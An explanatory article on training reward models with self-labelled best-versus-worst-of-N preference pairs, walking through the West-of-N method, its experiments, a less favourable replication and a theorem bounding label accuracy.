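# Training reward models on best-versus-worst-of-N pairs they label themselves

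## What is a best-versus-worst-of-N pair, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A best-versus-worst-of-N pair is two answers to the same prompt that a model, rather than a person, has labelled as preferred and rejected. To make one, a developer samples N answers from a language model, has a second model score each answer, and keeps only the top-scored answer as the preferred one and the bottom-scored answer as the rejected one. Such pairs can train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preference. Developers normally train reward models on human comparisons, but these are slow and expensive to collect and become less useful as the language model changes. Best-versus-worst-of-N pairs are meant to reduce the number of human comparisons needed.

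### The training loop

A pretrained language model predicts how a text continues, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual way to teach the second skill, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 labellers to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers then ranked several of the resulting model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without labellers. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred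 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The language model under training goes by the name of *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Here the action is a whole answer. Training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes:

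r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalizes drift, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting policy π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model was trained only on answers of a certain kind, and its scores are less reliable on other kinds.

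A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the highest score among N samples kept rising as N increased to 100, while the median score stayed the same. Meta's researchers then trained the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Because the reward model itself assigns these scores, the rise would appear whether or not human readers found the selected answers any better.

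### From comparisons to scores

The reward model learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The chosen answer is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected answer advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it.

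A comparison is not yet a score. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every answer has a score r and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of preferring A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 11 and 10 would also give 73%, since only the gap counts. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person comparing two answers perceives the true worth of each plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The model therefore predicts some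 disagreement, with about one label in four favouring the lower-scoring answer when the gap is 1.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels actually collected become as probable as possible. For a single pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the gap of 1 above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training corrects the parameters more strongly, raising B's score and lowering A's. The calculation doesn't depend on who supplied the label, so a developer can replace the person's choice with a model's without changing the procedure.

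Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of pairs with a known preference in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. RewardBench (2024) measures this on a fixed set of pairs in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning, and guessing earns 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, in which most questions require picking the one right answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it. They also found that the top reward model on a benchmark may not be the best one to train a policy against. A policy could do markedly worse when its reward model came from a different family of language models. A benchmark's answers come from various models, while a reward model in use has to score the answers of just one.

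### Why human pairs go stale

That one model also keeps changing during training. The labellers compared answers from an earlier policy or from other models, and by the middle of training the policy writes differently. Data are *on-policy* if the policy now in training wrote the answers, and *off-policy* otherwise. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, on-policy data must strictly come from the very latest version of the policy. Work on preference data uses the term more loosely, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts answers from a recent checkpoint.

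Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward model can reproduce human preference perfectly on every possible answer, so training finds the parameters that do best on the answers in the data. If those answers came from the first policy, the parameters suit the first policy. A later policy writes different answers, for which other parameters would generally do better. Collecting more pairs from the first policy does not help, because even an unlimited supply would lead to the same parameters.

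They tested refitting the reward model with more weight on the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write, which needs no new labels. On a summarisation task, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters, a one-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% with ordinary training. Part of that gain comes from moving the anchor of the drift penalty to a more recent policy, which the method also does. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, which suggests the reweighting itself added about four points.

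The *Llama 2* team collected over 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches because reward accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy starts writing new kinds of answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures this decline for the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on human pairs up to September 2024 agreed with the labellers on 72.5% of the September pairs, but on only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% of the October, November and December pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After the team added the December pairs to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 74.2%. Users' conversations also shifted between batches, so the policy's drift probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

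Decay is not inevitable either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps against a judge, a language model that grades answers. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the true share of correct answers throughout, even though the policy's answers were changing and the judge had been calibrated without them. But those tasks had an answer key and 100 steps is a short run, so it would be rash to expect the same from a judge of tone or helpfulness over months of retraining.

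The straightforward fix for stale pairs is to have people label new ones from each new policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that doing this properly costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and notes that many newcomers skip human data for that reason. Even OpenAI's original recipe was mostly off-policy, because Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

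### Labels without labellers

Self-training is an old way to deal with a shortage of labels in machine learning. A teacher model is trained on the few examples that people have labelled and then labels a large unlabelled collection. A student model is trained on both sets. The teacher's labels are called *pseudo-labels*, and practitioners often keep only the high-confidence ones. The idea goes back at least to H. Scudder's 1965 article on the error rates of adaptive pattern-recognition machines, which *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) cites as its starting point. Self-training has since improved image recognition and machine translation.

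The simplest way to apply self-labelling to preferences is to sample two answers to a prompt from the current policy, have an existing reward model or judge pick the better one, and add the pair to the training data. The answers are on-policy, and no human labeller is needed. But the two answers are often about equally good, and the model has to pick one anyway. A best-versus-worst-of-N pair avoids most of these close calls by sampling N answers and keeping only the two that the model rates best and worst.

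Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and suppose the policy writes four answers, so that N is 4. The model that supplies the labels, the *scorer*, rates them as follows (the example and its scores are invented):

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A. Ten to twelve minutes at a steady boil, then straight into cold water so that it stops cooking. | 2.1 |
| B. About eleven minutes at a steady boil. | 1.4 |
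| C. It depends on the egg. | 0.3 |
| D. Four minutes. | −0.9 |

The pair is A over D. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 3.0 corresponds to a 95% chance that A is the preferred answer. If the developer had drawn just two answers at random, they might have been A and B, whose gap of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% chance. The developer discards B and C, repeats the process for thousands of prompts, mixes the new pairs with any available human pairs, and trains a new reward model, the *retrained model*, on the combined set. Pace and colleagues built a method on such pairs called West-of-N, a name that blends "best" and "worst".

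The label on this pair happens to be right, since four minutes leaves the yolk runny. But the 95% is the scorer's estimate of its own reliability, and ranking the answers by length gives the same order as ranking them by score, so a scorer that only counted words would have produced the same pair. A human labeller who knew about eggs would have added outside information. The scorer's labels require no human labour, but they reflect only what it has already learned. The new information in the pair comes from the answers, which give the retrained model examples of how the current policy writes. It is unclear whether that is enough to make a better reward model, or whether the training mostly reinforces the scorer's existing biases, such as a preference for long answers.

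### Retraining the reward model or training the policy

The same pairs can also train the policy directly, which is easy to confuse with using them to train a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the starting policy.

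In 2023, Xu and colleagues trained a policy on best-versus-worst pairs, using a fixed, separate reward model as the scorer. In January 2024, Pace and colleagues used such pairs to retrain reward models, while Yuan, Pang and colleagues, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used them for DPO, with a single model both writing and grading the answers. Developers can check a retrained reward model for mistakes against fresh human pairs before they train any policy on its scores. DPO instead trains the policy directly on the scorer's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

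The case for on-policy answers is also less settled for DPO than for reward models, which have to score the policy's answers anyway. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of tuning across languages, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on another model's answers, and often nothing, whereas DPO on its own answers had come out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports opposite cases, where a policy's own answers helped it little and answers from a more distant source improved it. Its explanation is that the quality and variety of the answers can matter more than their source.

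## How does West-of-N work, and how much did it improve reward models?

West-of-N trains a model on a modest set of human comparisons, uses that model to label many new pairs, and trains a reward model on both the human comparisons and the new pairs. Pace and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a workshop poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their main experiments, the new pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points, at least as much as doubling the human data did. Another team, mostly at Google, tried the method a few months later and found no consistent gain.

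### The algorithm

Pace and colleagues split a set of human preference pairs in half. They trained the scorer on one half and kept only the prompts from the other. These prompts stand in for the unlabelled questions a developer would have in practice.

The scorer is a *pairwise* model. It takes a prompt with two answers, A and B, and outputs "A" or "B", with a probability for each. The reward models described so far are *pointwise*, meaning they score one answer at a time. A pointwise model places all answers on a single scale, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C. Human judgements don't always follow this rule, and a pairwise model trained on the same data tends to be more accurate. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer the policy writes, which a pairwise model doesn't give, so West-of-N uses the pairwise model only to label pairs.

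The policy then writes 64 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Near 0 the 64 answers would be almost identical, and at 1 the policy follows its own probabilities exactly. Among the 64, the aim is to find the two answers whose order the scorer is surest of:

(best, worst) = the pair (yᵢ, yⱼ) with the largest P(yᵢ preferred to yⱼ | x)

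A pointwise scorer would need only 64 scores to find the best and worst of 64 answers. A pairwise scorer would need 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons to check every pair, so Pace and colleagues ran an elimination tournament instead. They first paired the answers at random and compared each pair, which took 32 comparisons. They then compared the 32 winners with each other, dropping the loser each time, until only the best answer remained. This took 31 comparisons because each one removed one answer. Finding the worst answer among the 32 losers took another 31, with the winner dropped each time. The total is 32 + 31 + 31 = 94 comparisons, or 3N/2 − 2 for any even N.

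With the four egg answers from the previous section, the first round might match A with C and B with D, and A and B win. In the second round, A beats B and C beats D. The tournament finds the same pair as before, A over D, in four comparisons instead of the six needed to check every pair.

The saving has two drawbacks. If the scorer ranks the best of the 64 answers below its first-round opponent, that answer joins the losers and can no longer win. Winners and losers also never meet after the first round, so the scorer has usually not directly compared the answers it picks as best and worst. Measuring its confidence in their order takes one more comparison.

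West-of-N requires a lot of sampling, even though its tournaments keep the number of comparisons low. TL;DR, one of the datasets in the experiments, has about 64,000 human-labelled pairs, so half of it supplies at most 32,000 prompts. Writing 64 answers to each prompt produces up to about two million summaries, of which West-of-N keeps 64,000. The tournaments add up to about three million comparisons, while checking every pair would take about 65 million. All of this takes machine time but no human labelling.

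Two optional filters can then remove some of the pairs. A confidence filter keeps only pairs in which the scorer gives the best answer a high enough probability of beating the worst. A likelihood filter drops pairs containing an answer that the policy would rarely generate. Pace and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on validation data, then trained a pointwise reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and West-of-N pairs. They also proved a lower bound on the chance that a label is correct. The bound depends on how accurate the scorer's probabilities are.

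### The experiments

The TL;DR dataset contains 129,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and 64,000 pairs of model-written summaries that labellers compared. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains 170,000 pairs of answers from conversations with a chatbot. Labellers judged about 70% of those pairs for helpfulness and 30% for harmlessness, and Pace and colleagues treated the two parts as separate tests. The policy and the reward models were all versions of T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. A later version of the paper adds a smaller model, Gemma 2B, and UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions for which a language model supplied even the starting labels. T5-XXL and Gemma 2B are both small by today's standards, and the results don't show how the method would perform with a current frontier model as policy and scorer.

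The researchers compared West-of-N with two other ways to make preference pairs without human labellers. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) prompts a large language model to pick the better of two answers. Here, Google's PaLM 2 Bison relabelled answer pairs already in the datasets. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrast distillation) labels pairs without comparing the answers. For example, the developer asks a model for a coherent summary and then for an incoherent one, and labels the first as preferred.

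Pace and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs kept out of training, and the quality of the answers it led to. To test answer quality, they had each reward model select the highest-scoring of 64 new answers, and judge models compared that answer with a single one from the starting policy. For TL;DR, they also trained policies against the reward models by reinforcement learning and had the judges compare those in the same way. One judge was GPT-4, prompted with a few worked examples. The other, which they call the Autorater, was a small T5-Large model that they trained on the human test pairs to keep it independent of the reward models.

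The table below shows the results for TL;DR in percent. The first row is the *baseline*, a pointwise reward model trained on half of the human pairs and nothing else.

| Training pairs | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater | Best-of-64 win rate, GPT-4 | Win rate after RL, Autorater | Win rate after RL, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
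| Half + RLAIF | 71.1 | 88.3 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| Half + RLCD | 68.8 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| All of the human pairs | 71.6 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| Half + West-of-N | 72.5 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 70.9 |

West-of-N comes first in every column, but often by a small margin. The win rates come from roughly 1,000 prompts, so two equally good reward models could differ by about three points by chance. The paper also gives the baseline's Best-of-64 win rate under the Autorater as 85.2% in one place and 86.1% in another. The improvement of about five points over the baseline under the Autorater still looks real. The two-point improvement under GPT-4 might be due to chance, as might any of the leads in win rate over the full human data.

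On the Anthropic data, West-of-N raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% for helpfulness and from 70.2% to 72.3% for harmlessness. Doubling the human data gave 66.1% and 72.3%. GPT-4 slightly preferred the answers selected after doubling the human data, by 81.6% to 80.9% for helpfulness and 82.7% to 81.8% for harmlessness. The three tests support the claim that West-of-N pairs helped about as much as the same number of extra human pairs, but they don't show that West-of-N pairs helped more.

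The other two methods did less well. RLAIF changed accuracy by 0.6 points or less on all three tests. RLCD raised it by almost two points on harmlessness but lowered it by two on TL;DR. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the answers differed too. West-of-N used the policy's own answers, RLAIF used answers from the old datasets, and RLCD used answers that other models had written.

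The models used as judges are also a weak point. On the helpfulness test, adding RLAIF pairs raised the win rate from 77.5% to 80.5% according to GPT-4 but lowered it from 73.4% to 68.7% according to the Autorater, so at least one of them must be wrong about what people would prefer. The Autorater agreed with human labels on only 64.5% of helpfulness pairs that it had not trained on. GPT-4's prompt for the same task included three worked examples, and the longer answer wins in all three, including one where a paragraph about tipping taxi drivers beats a one-sentence recommendation. A reward model that favoured length would probably score well with GPT-4, even if people disagreed with its choices.

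### Where the gain comes from

Pace and colleagues tested whether any extra pairs would have helped, however the two answers were chosen. On TL;DR, they changed how they picked the answers and kept the rest of the method the same. One variant, ordinary self-training, samples two answers and has the scorer label them. Another, best-versus-random, matches the best of N answers with another one picked at random.

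| Training pairs | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy where labellers were confident (%) | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Half + ordinary self-training | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Half + best-versus-random | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| Half + West-of-N | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

Ordinary self-training, which uses random pairs, made the reward model 0.7 points worse. Pace and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels on responses of similar quality. With the same scorer and policy, best-versus-worst pairs made the reward model 1.6 points better. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper that selecting the best and worst responses matters.

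Best-versus-random is harder to interpret because it had the lowest accuracy of the four but a win rate 1.8 points above the baseline's. That difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that accuracy on human pairs depends on telling ordinary answers apart, while Best-of-N selection only requires recognising a very good one, and best-versus-random pairs contain plenty of those.

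Some of the gain may come from using a pairwise scorer, since the baseline in the tables is pointwise. The pairwise scorer, trained on the same half of the human pairs, had already reached 72.5% on TL;DR, the same accuracy as the retrained model. For helpfulness, the scorer reached 66.9% and the retrained model 66.7%. The retrained model did better than its scorer only for harmlessness, with 72.3% against 71.4%. On human pairs, then, West-of-N mostly transferred the scorer's accuracy to a model that can score single answers, a process called distillation. This is useful because reinforcement learning needs those single scores, but it is a more modest achievement than training a model to be more accurate than its own labels.

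Distillation can't be the whole explanation either, because ordinary self-training also passes on the scorer's labels, and it lowered accuracy. Pace and colleagues say the gains were greater with a pairwise scorer than with a pointwise one, which implies that a pointwise scorer also produced some gain.

This makes the comparison with doubled human data seem a little less impressive, because the reward model that used all the human pairs was trained on them directly, without a pairwise model in between. A fairer test would be to train a pairwise scorer on all the human pairs, distil it into a pointwise model, and check whether West-of-N on half of the data still performs as well.

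### The number of answers, the filters and the scorer

With N = 2, West-of-N is the same as ordinary self-training, and it made the reward model worse. As N rose, the retrained model soon overtook the baseline, and the gain kept growing up to N = 64. Pace and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gain should stop growing at some point. The best and worst answers in a very large sample are ones the policy would seldom write in normal use. The top-scored answer might also rank first because of a scoring error, which is more likely in a larger sample. They saw the first effect, but even at N = 64 the answers were far more typical of the policy than those in the human pairs. They saw no sign of the second. They considered 64 the largest practical N, so their results don't show what happens beyond it.

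A more recent experiment suggests that wrong labels, not the small sample itself, caused the harm at N = 2. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports tests with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the UltraFeedback prompts. A single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, defined the correct preference in both training and testing, so the labels could not be wrong. A larger N gave a more accurate reward model when pairs were scarce, but a small N did about as well when they were plentiful. Training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16, and needed half as many sampled answers. Even N = 2 was harmless without labelling errors, so a developer whose scorer makes mistakes has more reason to use a large N.

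Keeping only the pairs the scorer was most confident about further improved both accuracy and the Best-of-N win rate. Dropping the pairs the policy was least likely to generate raised accuracy by less, but the resulting model was better at picking good answers from the policy. The benefit of filtering by confidence is surprising, because an earlier team working on the same TL;DR data found that filtering *human* pairs this way made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtering shrinks the dataset, which matters less when a model can generate more pairs. Also, a model's choice in a close case may be nearly random, while a person's still carries some information about what people prefer.

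A better scorer also led to larger gains. On TL;DR, Pace and colleagues replaced the human half of the data with pairs from the two rival methods. West-of-N raised accuracy from 60.3% to 61.1% when it started from RLCD pairs, from 68.6% to 69.9% with RLAIF pairs, and from 70.9% to 72.5% with human pairs. The Anthropic results roughly fit this pattern, with gains of 1.2 points from a baseline of 65.5% and 2.1 points from 70.2%. Five results from three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a weaker scorer mislabels more pairs. If it holds, developers with poor reward models would gain the least, which is something of a drawback.

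No person labelled any of the RLAIF version's training pairs, although the policy had first learned to summarise from human-written examples. Its accuracy was 69.9%, a point below that of the baseline trained on half of the human pairs. Its Best-of-64 win rates were 86.2% under the Autorater and 74.8% under GPT-4, no lower than the baseline's.

### A second round

The Llama 2 team collected new human comparisons as its policy changed, and Pace and colleagues tried a similar loop without new human labels. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning and sampled new answers from it. They then used the first West-of-N reward model to label pairs of these answers, and trained a second reward model on those pairs, again mixed one to one with human pairs.

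Accuracy on human-labelled pairs fell from 72.5% with the first model to 71.5% with the second, and from 79.7% to 78.4% on the pairs where labellers had been confident. The second model still selected better answers according to the referees, with the Best-of-64 win rate rising from 90.4% to 91.2% under the Autorater and from 75.0% to 80.8% under GPT-4.

Pace and colleagues attribute the split to the source of the answers. Other models wrote the answers in the human pairs, while the second reward model had trained on answers from the improved policy. They argue that it had become better at judging such answers, but a test on the old human pairs could not show this. Their general point is sound, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives the same warning about accuracy on fixed benchmarks.

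The same numbers could also mean that the reward model drifts away from what labellers prefer as each round trains it further on a scorer's ratings, which would also lower its accuracy on human pairs. The higher win rate would then show only that the drift happened to match GPT-4's preferences. There is some reason to suspect this, because the win rate rose by almost six points when GPT-4 was the judge, too much to put down to chance, but by less than one point when the judge was the Autorater, which was trained on human labels. Pace and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may be biased, because it rated the RLAIF reward models so highly. But a win rate above 90% leaves little room for improvement, and the Autorater may judge the new policy's answers poorly because it was trained on the old human pairs. Also, no large language model labelled pairs in this experiment, so a drift towards GPT-4's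 preferences would have to come from the self-labelling itself.

Later work is relevant to both explanations but doesn't decide between them. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model does at Best-of-N selection, which makes it more surprising that accuracy and Best-of-64 results moved in opposite directions here. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares two reward models, one trained on pairs of answers from the starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and the other on pairs from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets of pairs. The policy trained with the first reward model had a win rate of 26.8%, and the policy trained with the second had a win rate of 22.4%, so the source of the answers does matter, as Pace and colleagues say.

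Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%. But the score on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against detailed criteria, was 0.303, almost the same as the 0.304 for the policy's own answers alone. GPT-4.1 was both the labeller and the judge of the win rates. The paper concludes that the reward model had learned superficial features from the stronger model's answers, and that these features can make a judge prefer an answer. A higher win rate from a model judge, such as the one in the second round of West-of-N, is therefore weak evidence of better answers when nothing else improves with it. Human raters could settle whether the second round improved the answers by comparing those that the first and second reward models select.

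### A less favourable test

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, used West-of-N as a baseline for their own method. Their method has a language model write one answer and then rewrite it to be better or worse in particular respects, such as accuracy or completeness, so the label is known in advance. They tested it on TL;DR, UltraFeedback and QA Feedback, a set of questions that come with Wikipedia passages. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models trained on the human-rated pairs alone, and then with West-of-N pairs added.

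| Reward model | QA Feedback (%) | UltraFeedback (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 | 63.7 → 60.9 | 79.7 → 88.3 | 74.6 → 75.0 |
| Gemini Nano-2 | 67.6 → 65.6 | 93.0 → 90.6 | 80.5 → 80.1 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | 70.3 → 67.2 | 90.6 → 93.0 | 71.5 → 71.1 |

Accuracy rose in three cases and fell in six, and the average change was close to zero. The accuracy of a fourth reward model, Gemma 2B, changed by less than half a point on UltraFeedback and TL;DR. The one large gain was 8.6 points for Gemini Nano-1 on UltraFeedback, probably because it had started out much less accurate there than the other models. Adding RLCD pairs also raised its accuracy by nine points.

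The falls are weak evidence too. Rounded to two decimals, 17 of the 18 accuracies in the table match multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the team scored the models on only 256 pairs, although the test sets are larger. If so, the 0.4-point fall for two of the models on TL;DR reflects a difference of one pair each, and chance could easily account for two or three points. The test gives no good evidence that West-of-N does harm, but it also doesn't reproduce the steady improvement that Pace and colleagues reported.

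Reward models trained only on West-of-N pairs were less accurate than those trained on human pairs in all nine cases, by between 4 and 16 points. Shen and colleagues note that this comparison favours the human pairs because they are more similar to the test pairs. In a pilot with QA Feedback, they also found that accuracy can drop when machine-made pairs outnumber human ones by seven to one, so the one-to-one mix in the original recipe may matter.

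Differences between the two teams' experiments could explain their different results. Pace and colleagues started from half of the human data, which left more room for improvement, while Shen and colleagues started from all of it. Shen and colleagues also don't report how many answers they sampled for each prompt or which model scored them. Judging by the earlier experiments, a small N or a weak scorer would lead to poor results. They also used West-of-N as a baseline for their own method, and teams often put less effort into tuning baselines.

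The ranking of the methods also changed. In the mixed setting, RLCD pairs did better than West-of-N pairs for all four reward models on all three datasets, whereas Pace and colleagues had found that RLCD did harm on TL;DR. One reason may be that Pace and colleagues' prompts described the summary they wanted with a single adjective, such as "clear" or "confusing", while Shen and colleagues gave the model a full page of criteria and, for QA Feedback, a reference answer. The other likely reason is that Shen and colleagues used a large model, PaLM 2-L, to write the answers for every method, so West-of-N lacked answers from the policy itself, which Pace and colleagues consider essential to its success.

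## How often are the labels on these pairs correct?

The labels are correct much more often than on random pairs if the scorer makes only ordinary mistakes. A scorer that orders two random answers correctly 70% of the time can order the highest- and lowest-scored of 64 answers correctly 99% of the time. But picking the highest-scored answer also tends to select answers that the scorer badly overrates. If there are enough of those, a larger N makes the labels less accurate.

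### Why extremes are easier

Suppose someone guesses from photographs which of two adults is older, and usually misjudges a person's age by several years. They will often be wrong about two people picked at random, because many pairs are close in age. If the pair is instead the oldest-looking and youngest-looking of 64 people, the same guesser will rarely be wrong, because the true age gap is usually decades.

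Reward models show the same effect on human-labelled pairs. The baseline that Pace and colleagues trained on half of the TL;DR data was seven points more accurate on pairs where the labellers were confident than on held-out pairs overall.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Assume that the quality of the policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and that the scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with quality. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

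quality = 0.6 × score + 0.8 × noise

where the noise is also normal and has nothing to do with the score. (The 0.8 is there because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.) Take two answers whose scores differ by g. Their expected difference in quality is 0.6g, and the two noise terms add a random part with a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. The label is right unless the random part reverses the order, so

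P(label correct) = Φ(0.6g / 1.13) = Φ(0.53g)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Sampling more answers widens the gap g between the top and bottom scores. Averaging over many pools of N answers gives these figures:

| N | Average gap between top and bottom score (standard deviations) | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 70% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 92% |
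| 16 | 3.5 | 96% |
| 64 | 4.7 | 99% |

A label is correct whenever the top-scored answer is better than the bottom-scored one, even if the scorer misses the best answer in the pool. At N = 64, the top-scored answer is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while the best answer is 2.3 above. The bottom-scored answer is on average 1.4 below the mean.

A correlation of 0.6 is roughly realistic. It implies 70% accuracy on random pairs, and the West-of-N scorers agreed with 67% to 73% of human labels. The comparison is loose because human labels contain mistakes, which make a scorer look worse than it is. The answers in human pairs also came from several models, so they may differ more than two answers from one policy do, which would make them easier to rank. With a correlation of only 0.3, the scorer would get 60% of labels right at N = 2 and 85% at N = 64. Choosing the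 best and worst from more answers therefore helps a weak scorer too, but it would still make far more errors than a scorer with a correlation of 0.6.

### GPT-4's verdict on the labels

Pace and colleagues checked the labels on their TL;DR pairs by asking GPT-4 which summary was better. GPT-4 agreed with the scorer more often as N grew, as the simple model predicts. At larger values of N, it agreed with the scorer's labels considerably more often than with human labels the labellers had been confident about. It also agreed more with a pairwise scorer than with a pointwise one, which fits the larger gains from pairwise scorers.

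The scorer labelled the extremes of a large pool and the people did not, so the comparison with human labels doesn't show that the scorer labels better than people do. People given the same extreme pairs would presumably do very well too.

GPT-4 also stands in for human judges, and Pace and colleagues suspected it of bias elsewhere in their results. If GPT-4 and the scorer are both biased towards something people don't prefer, GPT-4 will confirm the wrong labels along with the right ones. Length bias is less of a worry here than on the helpfulness test, because one of the five worked examples in the prompt for judging summaries praises the shorter summary for being concise. The check is good evidence that label quality rises with N, but weaker evidence of how high it gets.

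### The theorem

Pace and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how often the labels are correct. Suppose that, for any prompt and any pair of answers, the scorer's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other is off by at most ε. Then, as N grows, the label on the best-versus-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For example, if ε is 0.05 and N is large, at least 90% of the labels will be correct.

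To prove this, let B and W be the answers the scorer picks as best and worst, and let a and b be any other pair.

1. The scorer may be too confident about B and W, but by at most ε. So P*(B over W) ≥ P(B over W) − ε.
2. The scorer picked B and W because it was surest of their order. So P(B over W) ≥ P(a over b).
3. The scorer may be too hesitant about a and b, but again by at most ε. So P(a over b) ≥ P*(a over b) − ε.
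4. Putting these together, P*(B over W) ≥ P*(a over b) − 2ε. This holds for every pair, so it holds for a pair whose order people would be certain of, where P*(a over b) = 1. That gives P*(B over W) ≥ 1 − 2ε.

The error counts twice because the scorer can both overrate the pair it picks and underrate a clearer one.

Step 1 alone shows that if the scorer gives a pair's label a 97% probability of being correct and ε is 0.05, the label has at least a 92% chance of being correct, whatever the other answers are. This is why the filter keeps only the pairs with the highest scorer confidence.

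### What the theorem takes for granted

The last step requires a pair that people would be certain how to rank, and some prompts have none. If a competent policy answers "What is the capital of France?" 64 times, it will write "Paris" every time, and people could prefer one answer to another only for its phrasing. If people would agree on the clearest available pair only 70% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.7 − 2ε. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because its worst answers become harder to tell from its best.

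The guarantee also holds only as N grows toward infinity, and the proof doesn't show how large N has to be. The proof assumes a search over every answer the policy could write, but a real pool holds only N of them. If the only clearly bad answers to a prompt turn up once in a thousand samples, 94% of pools of 64 will contain none, and so will lack the pair the proof relies on, one the scorer is certain about. The tournament weakens the argument slightly more, because it doesn't always find the pair the scorer would be surest of.

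The assumption about ε is the most demanding. It covers the scorer's worst error on any pair, however odd the answers, and step 2 searches for the pairs with the highest P, including those where P is high because the scorer is wrong.

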